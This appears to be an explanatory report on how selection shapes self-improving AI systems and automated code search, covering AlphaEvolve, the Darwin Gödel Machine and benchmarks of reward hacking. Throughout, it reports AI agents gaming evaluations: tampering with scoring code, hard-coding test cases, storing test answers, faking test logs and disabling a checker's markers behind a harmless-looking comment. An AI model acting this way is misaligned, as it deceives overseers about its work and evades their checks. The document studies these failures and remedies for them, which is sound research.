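Locked programs copy themselves perfectly, and Harris proves that their share of the population approaches 100 percent. Fitness therefore reaches its maximum in a population where hardly any program still designs anything new. This does no harm in the model because a few unlocked programs always remain and continue the search. In a real population of limited size, the last unlocked program could disappear before the best design had appeared. Exact copiers similarly took over some of Hintze's populations and ended their adaptation.

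Even where the theorem holds, it concerns fitness rather than usefulness to people. Harris shows that if usefulness is bounded and its average varies smoothly with fitness, average usefulness converges to the average among programs with maximum fitness. That average may be low. If a single bad program could do unlimited harm, convergence gives no protection, because even a tiny share of bad programs could cause that harm.

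Harris applies the theorem to deception by giving each program two independent components, one that determines its capability and one that determines how well it deceives the people who evaluate it. The program's fitness is the sum of the two contributions. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, both contributions converge to their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3, average fitness converges to 13, which requires nearly every program to be close to the maximum on both.

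Harris's model lets programs improve at deception or capability without giving up any of the other, so deception does not displace capability the way the exploitable part displaced quality in the best-of-100 calculation. If programs had to divide limited computation between the two, selection would favour whichever added more fitness per unit. If a unit added 3 points when used for deception and 1 when used for capability, all of the computation would go to deception. The theorem therefore shows that capability offers no protection against deception, but it does not show how much capability deception would displace.

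Harris tentatively recommends basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving people, but programs could still game an automatic measure, as he acknowledges. Avida organisms evolved to behave differently in Ofria's automatic test, so objective criteria do not remove the advantage of concealing behaviour from a test.

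The model also leaves out much that real AI systems might do. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or change how they design successors in response to people or other programs, and they cannot combine code from two lineages. People's rules for allocating computing power also stay fixed.

### Searching toward the wrong target

In the best-of-100 calculation, the error varies between candidates, and testing more candidates still improves quality a little. Lo and Zhao study an error that is the same for every candidate because the evaluator has the wrong target.

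Their model reduces behaviour to one number. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and each individual chooses one of two actions. Those whose action fits the state have a fixed number of offspring, and the rest have none. The state is the same for everyone, so a lineage that always chose one action would die out the first time the other was right. If the first state occurs with probability p and a fraction f of the lineage chooses the matching action, long-run growth is highest when f = p. The growth that a lineage loses per generation by using any other f is:

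R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p has changed from 0.4 to 0.6 and a lineage still has f = 0.4. In each generation, an agent creates several variants, each of which moves f toward the evaluator's target by a random fraction of the distance, up to half. The evaluator keeps the closest variant, and learning then removes a tenth of the remaining distance. If the target is correct, f approaches 0.6 and the loss approaches zero.

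Now suppose the evaluator's target is 0.8. With ten variants per generation, f reaches about 0.75 on average after three generations. With one variant, this takes about five generations. The agent improves in every generation by the evaluator's measure, but its real performance improves only until f passes 0.6 and then gets worse. The lineage ends up worse off than it started, losing about 10 percent of its growth per generation near f = 0.8, compared with about 8 percent at f = 0.4.

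The theorem holds for any wrong target other than the starting behaviour. The distance the evaluator measures from the target shrinks as fast as it would if the target were correct, so the mistake can't be detected from the rate of measured progress. Lo and Zhao cite related evidence from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who found that optimising harder against a reward model, a network trained to predict people's judgements, can widen the gap between measured and true quality.

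Natural selection can correct the population if some individuals already behave correctly and reproduction depends on real outcomes. Suppose one individual in 10,000 starts with the correct value, f = 0.6. If the evaluator's target is 0.8, the correct lineage makes up half the population after roughly 90 generations. If the target is 0.65, this takes roughly 1,700 generations because the correct lineage has a much smaller advantage. A smaller error in the measure therefore does less damage in each generation but takes much longer to correct. When the same evaluator also decides which lineages reproduce, as a test suite does in automated programming, selection does not correct the error.

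In this simplified model, every variant moves toward the target, so the agent never goes backwards, and the evaluator always identifies the closest variant. The target and the agent's skill at searching stay fixed, and the agent cannot alter the evaluator. Lo and Zhao expect adaptation to accelerate if improved agents also become better at improving themselves. A real agent that got better at searching might also find ways to manipulate the evaluator.

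### Which traits spread during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, a standard way to train language models to reason and act as agents, involves selection but no self-copying. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader gives each attempt a reward. Training then changes the weights to make attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely. The attempts are the variants, and a tendency in the weights carries over to the next round.

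Much of this process can consist of choosing among strategies the model already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) distinguishes this selection from making a strategy work better, and reports that selection can matter more. Training could also match different problems to different strategies that had appeared in the model's earlier training data. Training can therefore spread a bad habit that is rare at the start. As a simplified example, suppose 1 percent of attempts show some habit and earn an average reward of 0.9, while the others earn 0.6. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the habit appears in more than half of all attempts after 12 rounds.

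*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for predicting which traits will spread during training. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it in several training pipelines. They aim to identify which pressures spread misaligned traits so that developers can remove those pressures.

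One prediction concerns reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what the grader will reward and acts on that. For a given amount of computation, more varied training should favour strategies that work in many environments, and reward-seeking is one of them. (An environment here is a kind of task together with its grader.)

*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, uses a toy model to suggest how training in a variety of environments could favor reward-seeking. In each attempt, the system being trained either reasons about reward or relies on a skill specific to that environment, and it gets better at whichever approach it uses more. In a single environment, the specific skill may prevail because it gets most of the practice. With many environments, practice at working out what a grader rewards can carry over from one to the next, so reward-seeking improves in all of them at once. The rarer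 reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to become the main approach.

This result depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and carrying over to new environments at least as well as specific skills do. It also assumes that getting better at a task through either one does not improve the other, which the essay calls unrealistic. One commenter adds that reasoning about reward should take extra effort, which may not be worth it if a model needs the specific skill anyway.

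A model can seek reward without gaming the measure. If the grader rewards good work, a reward-seeking model will do good work and score much like a model that aims only to do the task well. The two would behave differently where the grader has a loophole, or where the reward-seeking model predicts that the grader will reward something other than what users want.

The same company and OpenAI used such a conflict to test for reward-seeking. They took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and trained each on documents describing what its grader wanted and what others, such as its users, wanted. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is a reason not to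 assume that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward, though it does not refute the original result, because it was one person's course project on a different model.

Gaming the measure is easier to observe. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model as an auditor to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. At first they scored each investigation on its own. One version of the score measured how concerning the results were, and another rewarded the auditor in tests where the researchers had planted a behaviour to find. The auditor gamed both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established.

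Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario, and this method was harder to game. They also included models with nothing to hide. Without these, the auditor raised too many false alarms. After this training, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever raised a false alarm and scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The realism score of its investigations also rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although the reward did not score realism separately.

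## Automated code generation: keeping the programs that score best

In automated code search, a language model proposes a change to a program, an evaluator scores the new version, and the system stores the versions that score well for the model to change again. The system copies the programs, which do not copy themselves. The model supplies the variation, and the evaluator selects among the results.

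### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's 2023 forerunner, FunSearch, as the first case in which functions written by a language model led to a new, provable result on an open scientific problem. FunSearch changed a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from the model. AlphaEvolve can change a whole file of several hundred lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of suggestions.

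Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, set out the cycle:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs a program and returns one or more scores.
2. The system draws a parent program and some other earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
3. A language model writes an edit, which consists of the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
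4. The system applies the edit to a copy of the parent and runs the evaluator. Cheap tests come first, so that faulty programs never reach the expensive ones.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

The database also keeps a variety of programs, because the search could get stuck if it always built on the current best one. Each new program keeps every line that the edit doesn't change, so useful changes accumulate.

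A stronger model usually proposes better edits, but variety matters too. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, found that a search using only the most capable model sometimes did worse than one that occasionally used a cheaper model as well. They suggest that the weaker model's ideas, though worse on average, added variance. On one fairly easy problem, many runs with the cheapest model beat the best published result at a cost of a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

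In most of the mathematical work, the evolving program searches for an answer instead of having one written into it. It has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and it is scored on the quality of what it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore produce a program that runs millions of trials, each of which takes little compute. The programs that score best early on tend to make large improvements from a poor start, while those that score best later make fine adjustments.

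Newer systems let the model control more of the search. AlphaEvolve uses fixed rules to choose the parent program, whereas the agent in *AgentDiscover* (2026) reads the record of past attempts and decides what to try next. A separate verifier still does the scoring.

### Verified gains

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it at two levels handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. Methods with fewer than 49 existed before AlphaEvolve, but they could not be applied recursively to larger matrices or worked only in special number systems. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes in all.

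The search began with a standard optimisation program and took 15 successive changes to reach the version that Novikov and colleagues show. The evaluator rounded every number in a proposed method to the nearest whole or half number before checking it. Without this step, a method that was only approximately right could have passed as exact.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems where the goal is to find an object with some extreme property, such as a dense packing of shapes. It matched the best known object in about 75 percent of cases and found a better one in about 20 percent. Some of the improvements are tiny, such as lowering one bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Georgiev and colleagues extended the work to 67 problems, again mostly matching earlier results and sometimes improving them.

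Google also uses programs that AlphaEvolve found. According to Google Cloud, a better way of scheduling jobs recovers 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made a kernel, a small program that performs one heavy calculation on a specialised chip, 23 percent faster. This kernel is used to train Gemini, the language model behind AlphaEvolve, and the faster version shortened training by 1 percent. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists later gains, including 30 percent fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. In a power-grid problem, a neural network found a workable solution in over 88 percent of cases, up from 14 percent.

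### What the search changes

A higher score does not show what kind of change produced it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four AlphaEvolve-like systems on 16 problems, with 100 rounds per run. They had a language model classify every edit and checked 200 of its classifications against a person's.

The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although edits that changed the program's overall structure, made it more efficient or brought in outside software were more likely to raise the score. About 30 percent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines that an earlier edit had deleted. The winning program was typically four to six edits away from the starting program, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to it.

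Ten of the problems came from programming contests and had both public and private tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the best programs on the private tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems they attempted. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

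### How much of the measured gain is real

A larger measurement comes from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues. They ran code search with three leading models and compared the score available to the search with a more realistic score hidden from it. For 43 tasks based on KernelBench, a collection of kernel-writing problems, the visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole neural network that used it. For ten contest problems from ALE-Bench, the hidden score came from a fuller set of test cases.

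The visible score rose without any real gain in 73.8 percent of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8 percent of the ALE-Bench ones. Longer searches did worse, as expected from the best-of-100 calculation when the exploitable part of the score varies widely. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

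The workshop paper calls all such cases reward hacking, but the rates include every missing gain, whatever the cause. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 1 percent of training time shortens training by only 0.5 percent, which a small timing error could hide. Someone would have to read the programs to find out how many failures involve gaming.

In Gallego's *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), three models wrote kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. Each search kept one program at a time and replaced it only when a new version scored higher. In 53 of 65 searches, the final program was at least 5 percent faster than the starting program in the settings the evaluator tested. Gallego then ran each of these 53 programs once in a setting the search had never used, such as a different problem size. Sixteen of the 53 gains, or 30 percent, did not carry over to the new setting.

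| Why the gain did not carry over | Programs | Example: speed in tested settings | Same example: speed in the held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program favoured the tested settings | 9 | 8.14 times the original | 0.90 times |
| The program gave wrong results in untested settings | 2 | 36.5 times | wrong output |
| The method suited only the test data | 3 | 6.87 times | 1.02 times |
| The hardware left no room for a gain | 2 | 1.40 times | 1.01 times |

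In the first example, one parameter always had the value 2 during the search. The model wrote a fast code path for that value, which it described as "the benchmark case", and left a slow path for all others. Nobody had told any of the models to game the score. The search kept whatever ran fastest in the tested settings, and speed in other settings did not affect the score.

The 30 percent figure has errors in both directions. Two of the sixteen failures were real improvements that did not show up on the hardware. Four programs counted as successes even though they contained a special code path for the held-out setting, which the instructions for three tasks had accidentally revealed. When Gallego removed this information and repeated the searches, the special code paths disappeared, and one program's held-out speed fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original.

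Gallego ran each combination of model and task only once, on one type of chip, so the exact rate is uncertain. The other 37 gains carried over to the held-out settings, and some were large. On one task, the models achieved speed-ups of 4.8 to 27 times even though the held-out setting used a different number system.

A standard statistical bound shows why a handful of test settings offers so little protection. Suppose the evaluator tests N settings drawn at random, scores lie in a range of width B, and the search receives k bits of feedback in total. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, the winner's true average score is no more than r below its measured score, where

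r = B √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N )

More feedback raises r because it gives the search more information about the particular settings under test. If a search runs for ten rounds and receives only whether each new program beat the old one, k = 10. With β = 0.05 and three settings, r is then 1.33 times B, which is more than the whole range of possible scores, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of B takes about 530 settings. Gallego's searches received detailed measurements in every round, roughly 1,920 bits in all, and would need about 67,000 settings for the same r. The bound covers the worst possible search, and most of Gallego's gains were real with only a few settings, although it was impossible to tell which ones from the visible score.

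### Parts that work only on their own

Some programs pass every test separately but fail when combined. In *FastKernels* (2026), four agents wrote kernels that were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the production versions. Agent-written versions of 71 larger modules, which contain smaller kernels, beat the production versions. When agent-written kernels also replaced the smaller parts, 26 of the 71 modules gave wrong results. Building the modules in order, so that each agent worked with the parts it had already generated, increased the number of correct modules that beat production from 45 to 80.

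Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), the team behind the workshop paper, built a benchmark around this problem called *SpecBench*. It gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features in ways the written specification requires. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates tended to grow with the size of the task. The threshold for the largest 10% of gaps rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gaps.

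The most common failure was a program whose features worked only in isolation. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its features could not share information about a query. Deliberate exploits were rare but could be extreme. One agent, asked to write a compiler, instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a lookup table, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because it scored lower than the lookup table on the visible tests.

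Even under human supervision, generated code can score well on its tests and still fail at things they don't cover. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under continuous human guidance, with a respected collection of over 900 test programs as the target. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected. The original tests contained only valid programs.

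### Whether abler models game more

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of loop, in which a user repeatedly asks an agent for a higher score. The agents built prediction programs for 34 machine-learning tasks. They could read the files containing the correct answers to the public test, while a second test stayed hidden. The researchers counted a run as exploitative if the agent used the public answers as a shortcut, for instance by copying them into its predictions.

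Agents exploited the public test in 403 of 1,326 runs, and at least once on every task. More capable agents did so more often. Chen and colleagues ranked 13 agents by their results on the hidden test and by how often they exploited the public one, and the rank correlation was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty. (A value of 1 would mean identical rankings.) GPT-5.4 exploited the public test in 97 percent of its runs, and one of the Llama models never did. Since the 13 agents come from only four model families, part of the correlation may reflect differences between developers.

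SpecBench shows the opposite trend, with smaller gaps for stronger models. The two results are compatible because they measure different failures. In Chen and colleagues' tasks, the answers lay in readable files, and an agent only had to notice and use them, which could hold it back on the hidden test. GPT-5.4 finished only a little above the middle of the hidden-test ranking. Chen and colleagues explain that many GPT runs stopped soon after reaching a perfect public score, which left little time to improve the underlying model. In SpecBench, most of the gap came from badly designed programs, and stronger models design better ones. Some evidence also suggests that gaming can fall as agents improve. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), gaming declined on kernel tasks along a lineage of agents that rewrote their own scaffolds, even though nobody had selected for less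 gaming.

### Detecting gaming

A held-out test works only if it differs from the visible test in the right way. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) hid a random selection of the test cases for each of 154 programming problems. The hidden cases revealed little that a language model judge could not find by reading the program. Some correct but slow programs failed a hidden case. Three of Claude Code's programs used a rule of thumb that did not solve the problem, yet passed both sets of tests because the cases were too alike. Gallego's held-out settings and SpecBench's combined features revealed more because they differed in kind from the visible tests.

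A model may still predict what a held-out test contains. For example, standard cryptographic methods come in a few well-known sizes, and a program can include special code for each. Gallego found that unusual problem sizes and changes in the data distribution were harder to predict.

The judges in EvilGenie were highly effective in clear cases, but their misses are harder to count because people reviewed the solutions that a judge or a test had flagged and only spot-checked the rest. A judge that reads code can also overlook gaming that leaves no visible trace. One of Gallego's kernels contained no special route, yet it ran at 2.1 times the original speed in the tested settings and 0.34 times in the held-out one, where more frequent calls to a rewritten routine used up the chip's fastest storage.

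Faulty tests can lead to gaming. In nine of EvilGenie's problems, the tests contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers to specific test cases in four of these nine problems, but in only one of the other 145.

### Preventing gaming

Researchers have measured the effects of several remedies. The rows below use different measures of gaming, so the results can be compared only within a row.

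| Remedy | Measure | Without the remedy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked evaluator | runs with successful tampering | about 50% | 0% |
| Repeated repair, KernelBench | attacks with known exploits that succeeded | 62% | 0% |
| Repeated repair, Terminal Bench | attacks with known exploits that succeeded | 50% | 39% |
| Layered checks in live contests | hacked submissions | 3.45% | 0.37% |
| Explicit prohibition | runs that exploited the public test | 100% | 8.3% |
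| Self-critique after a rise in score, KernelBench | visible gains without real ones | 78.5% | 59.1% |
| Self-critique after a rise in score, ALE-Bench | visible gains without real ones | 44.1% | 64.8% |

The simplest protection is to keep the evaluator where the agent cannot change it. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, gave agents a workspace that contained the scoring code, and the agents altered that code in about half of their runs. Scoring with an untouched outside copy made the alterations useless but increased running time by 25 to 31 percent. It did not stop a scripted attacker from training on the test data; preventing that required separate limits on file access. The agents used small language models, so leading models may tamper at a different rate.

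Locking the evaluator also leaves any loopholes in place. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to try to pass 1,968 benchmark tasks without solving them. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16 percent), for example by replacing required software with imitations or reading answers from unprotected files. The researchers then automated the repair. One model looks for an exploit, a second changes the evaluator to block it, and a solver checks that legitimate solutions still pass. The cycle repeats until the first model fails to find another exploit or the budget runs out.

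The repairs worked much better on KernelBench than on Terminal Bench. All KernelBench tasks share one evaluator, so a repair made for one task protects the rest, while each Terminal Bench task has its own tests. Repairs can also make an evaluator too strict. On KernelBench, the solver was a single reference solution, and the repaired evaluator rejected a legitimate way of loading code that this solution did not use.

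Live contests receive submissions from people as well as agents, and the exploits keep changing. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, combined fixed rules with a check for speeds the hardware cannot physically reach and a language-model judge. Each new exploit that the judge flagged with confidence led to another fixed rule. Hacked submissions fell after the change, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so some of the drop could reflect different participants or exploits that the checks missed.

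Telling agents not to exploit the public test nearly eliminated the behaviour in Chen and colleagues' experiment. When users in their study pushed harder for a better score, the first exploit came in round 4 on average instead of round 20. Gallego found that prohibitions can fail. The instructions for one kernel task forbade writing the settings into the program as constants, but they allowed the winning program to read the setting when it ran and take a special route if the value was the tested one. A ban on using the test answers would have ruled out this shortcut however it was written.

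Self-critique is the least reliable remedy. In the workshop paper's experiments, a model reviewed its search history and judged whether it was exploiting the test. Doing this after a randomly chosen 15 percent of steps helped on KernelBench, but doing it after 10 or 20 percent did not. Part of the effect may be chance, since there is no obvious reason why only the middle value should work. Self-critique also left the evaluator unchanged, so an exploit still earned a higher score.

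Giving agents more visible tests had mixed results too. In SpecBench, adding tests of combined features cut the gap for a database from 35 percentage points to 9, but the gap for a compiler grew by 25 points. Better tests can't supply a missing ability, but they help an agent that could do the work and lacked the feedback.

### Proofs as scores

Some goals can be checked exactly, which leaves little opportunity to game the score. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, a 2026 paper, describes a search for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. A short program can count the ones and look for the forbidden patterns. A grid that passes is a valid answer, even if the code that produced it is strange.

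Checking one object exactly does not establish a general rule. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes asked AlphaEvolve for a program that would solve a problem for every size n, and scored it on a range of sizes. A program that succeeds for every n up to 20 could still fail at 21. A proof can cover all sizes at once, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that each step follows from the ones before it. This check uses no test cases that could be memorised.

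In one project, Georgiev and colleagues combined the two methods. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. Another Google system, Deep Think, then proved that the construction works and derived a formula for its size. A third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* calls for mathematical discoveries by AI in general to have either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies the result.

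A proof checker is more useful for checking the result of a search than as the search's only guide. AlphaEvolve works best when small improvements raise the score a little, but a proof checker rejects a nearly complete proof just as it rejects nonsense. The checker also needs the same protection as any other evaluator, because an agent that could replace it could get changes accepted without a proof.

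Even a sound checker cannot show that the formal statement is what people intended. For example, a program that returns an empty list, like GenProg's, provably satisfies the statement that a sorting program's output is always in order. The statement must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input. Likewise, a formal compiler specification that covered only valid programs would not rule out accepting faulty ones, as Claude's compiler did.

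The assumptions need the same attention. Gallego used Lean to check the mathematics behind the bound on test scores, entering two well-known inequalities as assumptions. Lean verified that the theorems follow from these inequalities, but it could not check whether a real search meets the theorems' conditions, such as test settings being drawn at random. Someone who knows the problem still has to read the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

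## Agents that rewrite their own code

A self-modifying agent edits the code, prompts or weights that it runs on, so an edit can make it better at finding further improvements or leave it unable to make any more edits. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, improves other programs, and its own search procedure does not change during a run.

### Proving a change before making it

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. His Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, starts with a formal description of its code, its hardware, its surroundings and the utility it should maximise. While one part of the program works on its tasks, another searches for a proof that some rewrite would bring more expected utility than leaving the code as it is and searching further. A rewrite may alter any part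 of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

Nobody can prove that a change to an agent built on a language model will improve it. Proving that a new testing tool helps, for example, would require a mathematical description of how the model will behave once it has the tool, and nobody has one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent that works with another, so even an apparently obvious improvement can do harm. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), programs that rewrite their own code became feasible only with powerful language-model agents, which test their changes instead of proving that they help.

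### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system that Zhang and colleagues built starts with one simple coding agent. Its language model can run shell commands and can view or overwrite whole files, and the model's weights never change. An outer program then repeats the following cycle:

1. The outer program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few working children.
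2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed and the results of that task's hidden tests. It then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own code.
4. The outer program tests the child on ten programming tasks. A child that can still edit code goes on to more tasks, and the most promising ones go on to more again.
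5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise the outer program discards it.

The archive therefore holds only viable offspring, since an agent that cannot edit code cannot produce a child. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of working children it already has. A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves 20 percent. Once the better agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045 and the two are about equally likely to reproduce. Weak agents thus keep some chance of leaving descendants. This mattered in practice, because the ancestors of the best agent included two that scored lower than their own parents.

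Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported to software projects, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of tasks, up from 20.0 percent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The Polyglot run selected agents using only 50 of the exercises, on which the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent. About a third of that gain disappeared on the full benchmark, as usually happens when the top scorer is picked from a noisy test.

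Most of the edits were practical. The best SWE-bench agent could view part of a file and replace a single passage, whereas the original agent had to rewrite the whole file. The best agent also made several attempts at each task and used a model to choose among them.

The researchers also ran versions of the system with one component missing.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 exercises) |
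|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, the agents it produced still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, versus 30 in the full system. Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore did not depend on the editor getting better. Self-modification may account for the rest. In the full system, 51.3 percent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the editor stayed the same.

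Removing the archive reduced performance far more. That version keeps the newest working agent without selecting for performance, so every later agent inherits any poor edit. Always creating new agents from the best one recovered more than half of the lost gain on both benchmarks, and keeping weaker agents available recovered the rest. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the differences between versions are larger than the variation between those runs.

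The improvements were general enough to carry over to other models and tasks. The SWE-bench agent evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its scaffold also raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0 to 59.5 percent and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0 to 33.0 percent. On Polyglot, which it had not evolved on, the agent scored 28.9 percent, almost as much as the agent that had. In a separate run, an agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in the other languages as one evolved on all of them.

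The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. It scored 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent. When the researchers replaced its model with either of the two Claude models, its scaffold raised that model's Polyglot score by little more than one point.

### Faked logs and missing markers

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes agents that faked their test results. When its context became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as text without running anything. In one log, the model reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained why that speed was expected, although no test had run. The false report stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later proceeded as if its code had passed.

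Sakana AI counts the false log as reward hacking. But SWE-bench scores an agent by running hidden tests on the code it submits, so a false log could not raise the score directly. It was more likely to lower the score, because the agent would stop looking for errors.

Agents clearly gamed their scores when Zhang and colleagues tried to stop them from faking tool use. The researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine again for 150 cycles, this time scoring each agent from 0 to 2 on its tool use in three SWE-bench tasks. An agent earned up to 1 point for logs without faked tool use and, if its logs were clean, could earn up to 1 more for using real tools whenever it called the model.

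To detect faked tool output, the researchers had the agent's code write markers into the log whenever a tool ran. A model that imitated a tool's output tended to imitate the markers too, so a checking function looked for markers in the text the model had written. The researchers hid this function from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

One agent scored 1.67 without gaming the check. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and tried various remedies, such as deleting reports of tools that had not run. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits to the original code. Its code no longer wrote the markers that the checking function looked for. The model therefore had none to imitate, and the function found nothing whether or not the model was still faking tool use. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which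 looks like routine tidying. The researchers found the change because the archive records every edit and which agent made it.

Locking the evaluator made tampering useless in Atinafu and Cohen's experiments, but it would not have prevented this. The checking function was already out of the agent's reach, but it depended on evidence that the agent's own code produced. A score is safe from such edits only if it rests on evidence from outside the code that the agent can change. For example, the agent's sandbox could record every command, and a checker could compare that record with the actions reported in the model's output. No edit to the scaffold could then remove the evidence, provided the agent could not alter the sandbox.

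Zhang and colleagues found that hiding the checking functions from agents somewhat reduced how often they gamed the score. But a process that kept only the top scorer would still have discarded the agent that had reduced the problem being checked for and kept the one that had disabled the check.

### Editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change how it chooses parents or the instructions that turn a failed task into a proposal. It also relies on self-editing being a coding task. Agents selected for writing poetry would not necessarily get better at rewriting their own code. Adding a second agent to improve the editing procedure would not solve the problem, because the second agent would itself be fixed, and a third agent added to improve the second would have the same limitation.

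*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) avoids this regress by combining two agents in one program that can edit itself. The task agent does the work on which the system is scored, and the meta agent makes the edits. Initially, the task agent makes just one call to a language model. The meta agent receives the code, the results of earlier versions and the number of cycles left, and can change any of the code, including its own instructions.

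Although this system was not designed for coding, it improved about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. It also improved at reviewing scientific papers and at designing rewards for training robots, including on held-out tasks. Earlier self-improving systems did poorly in these areas unless people adapted them first.

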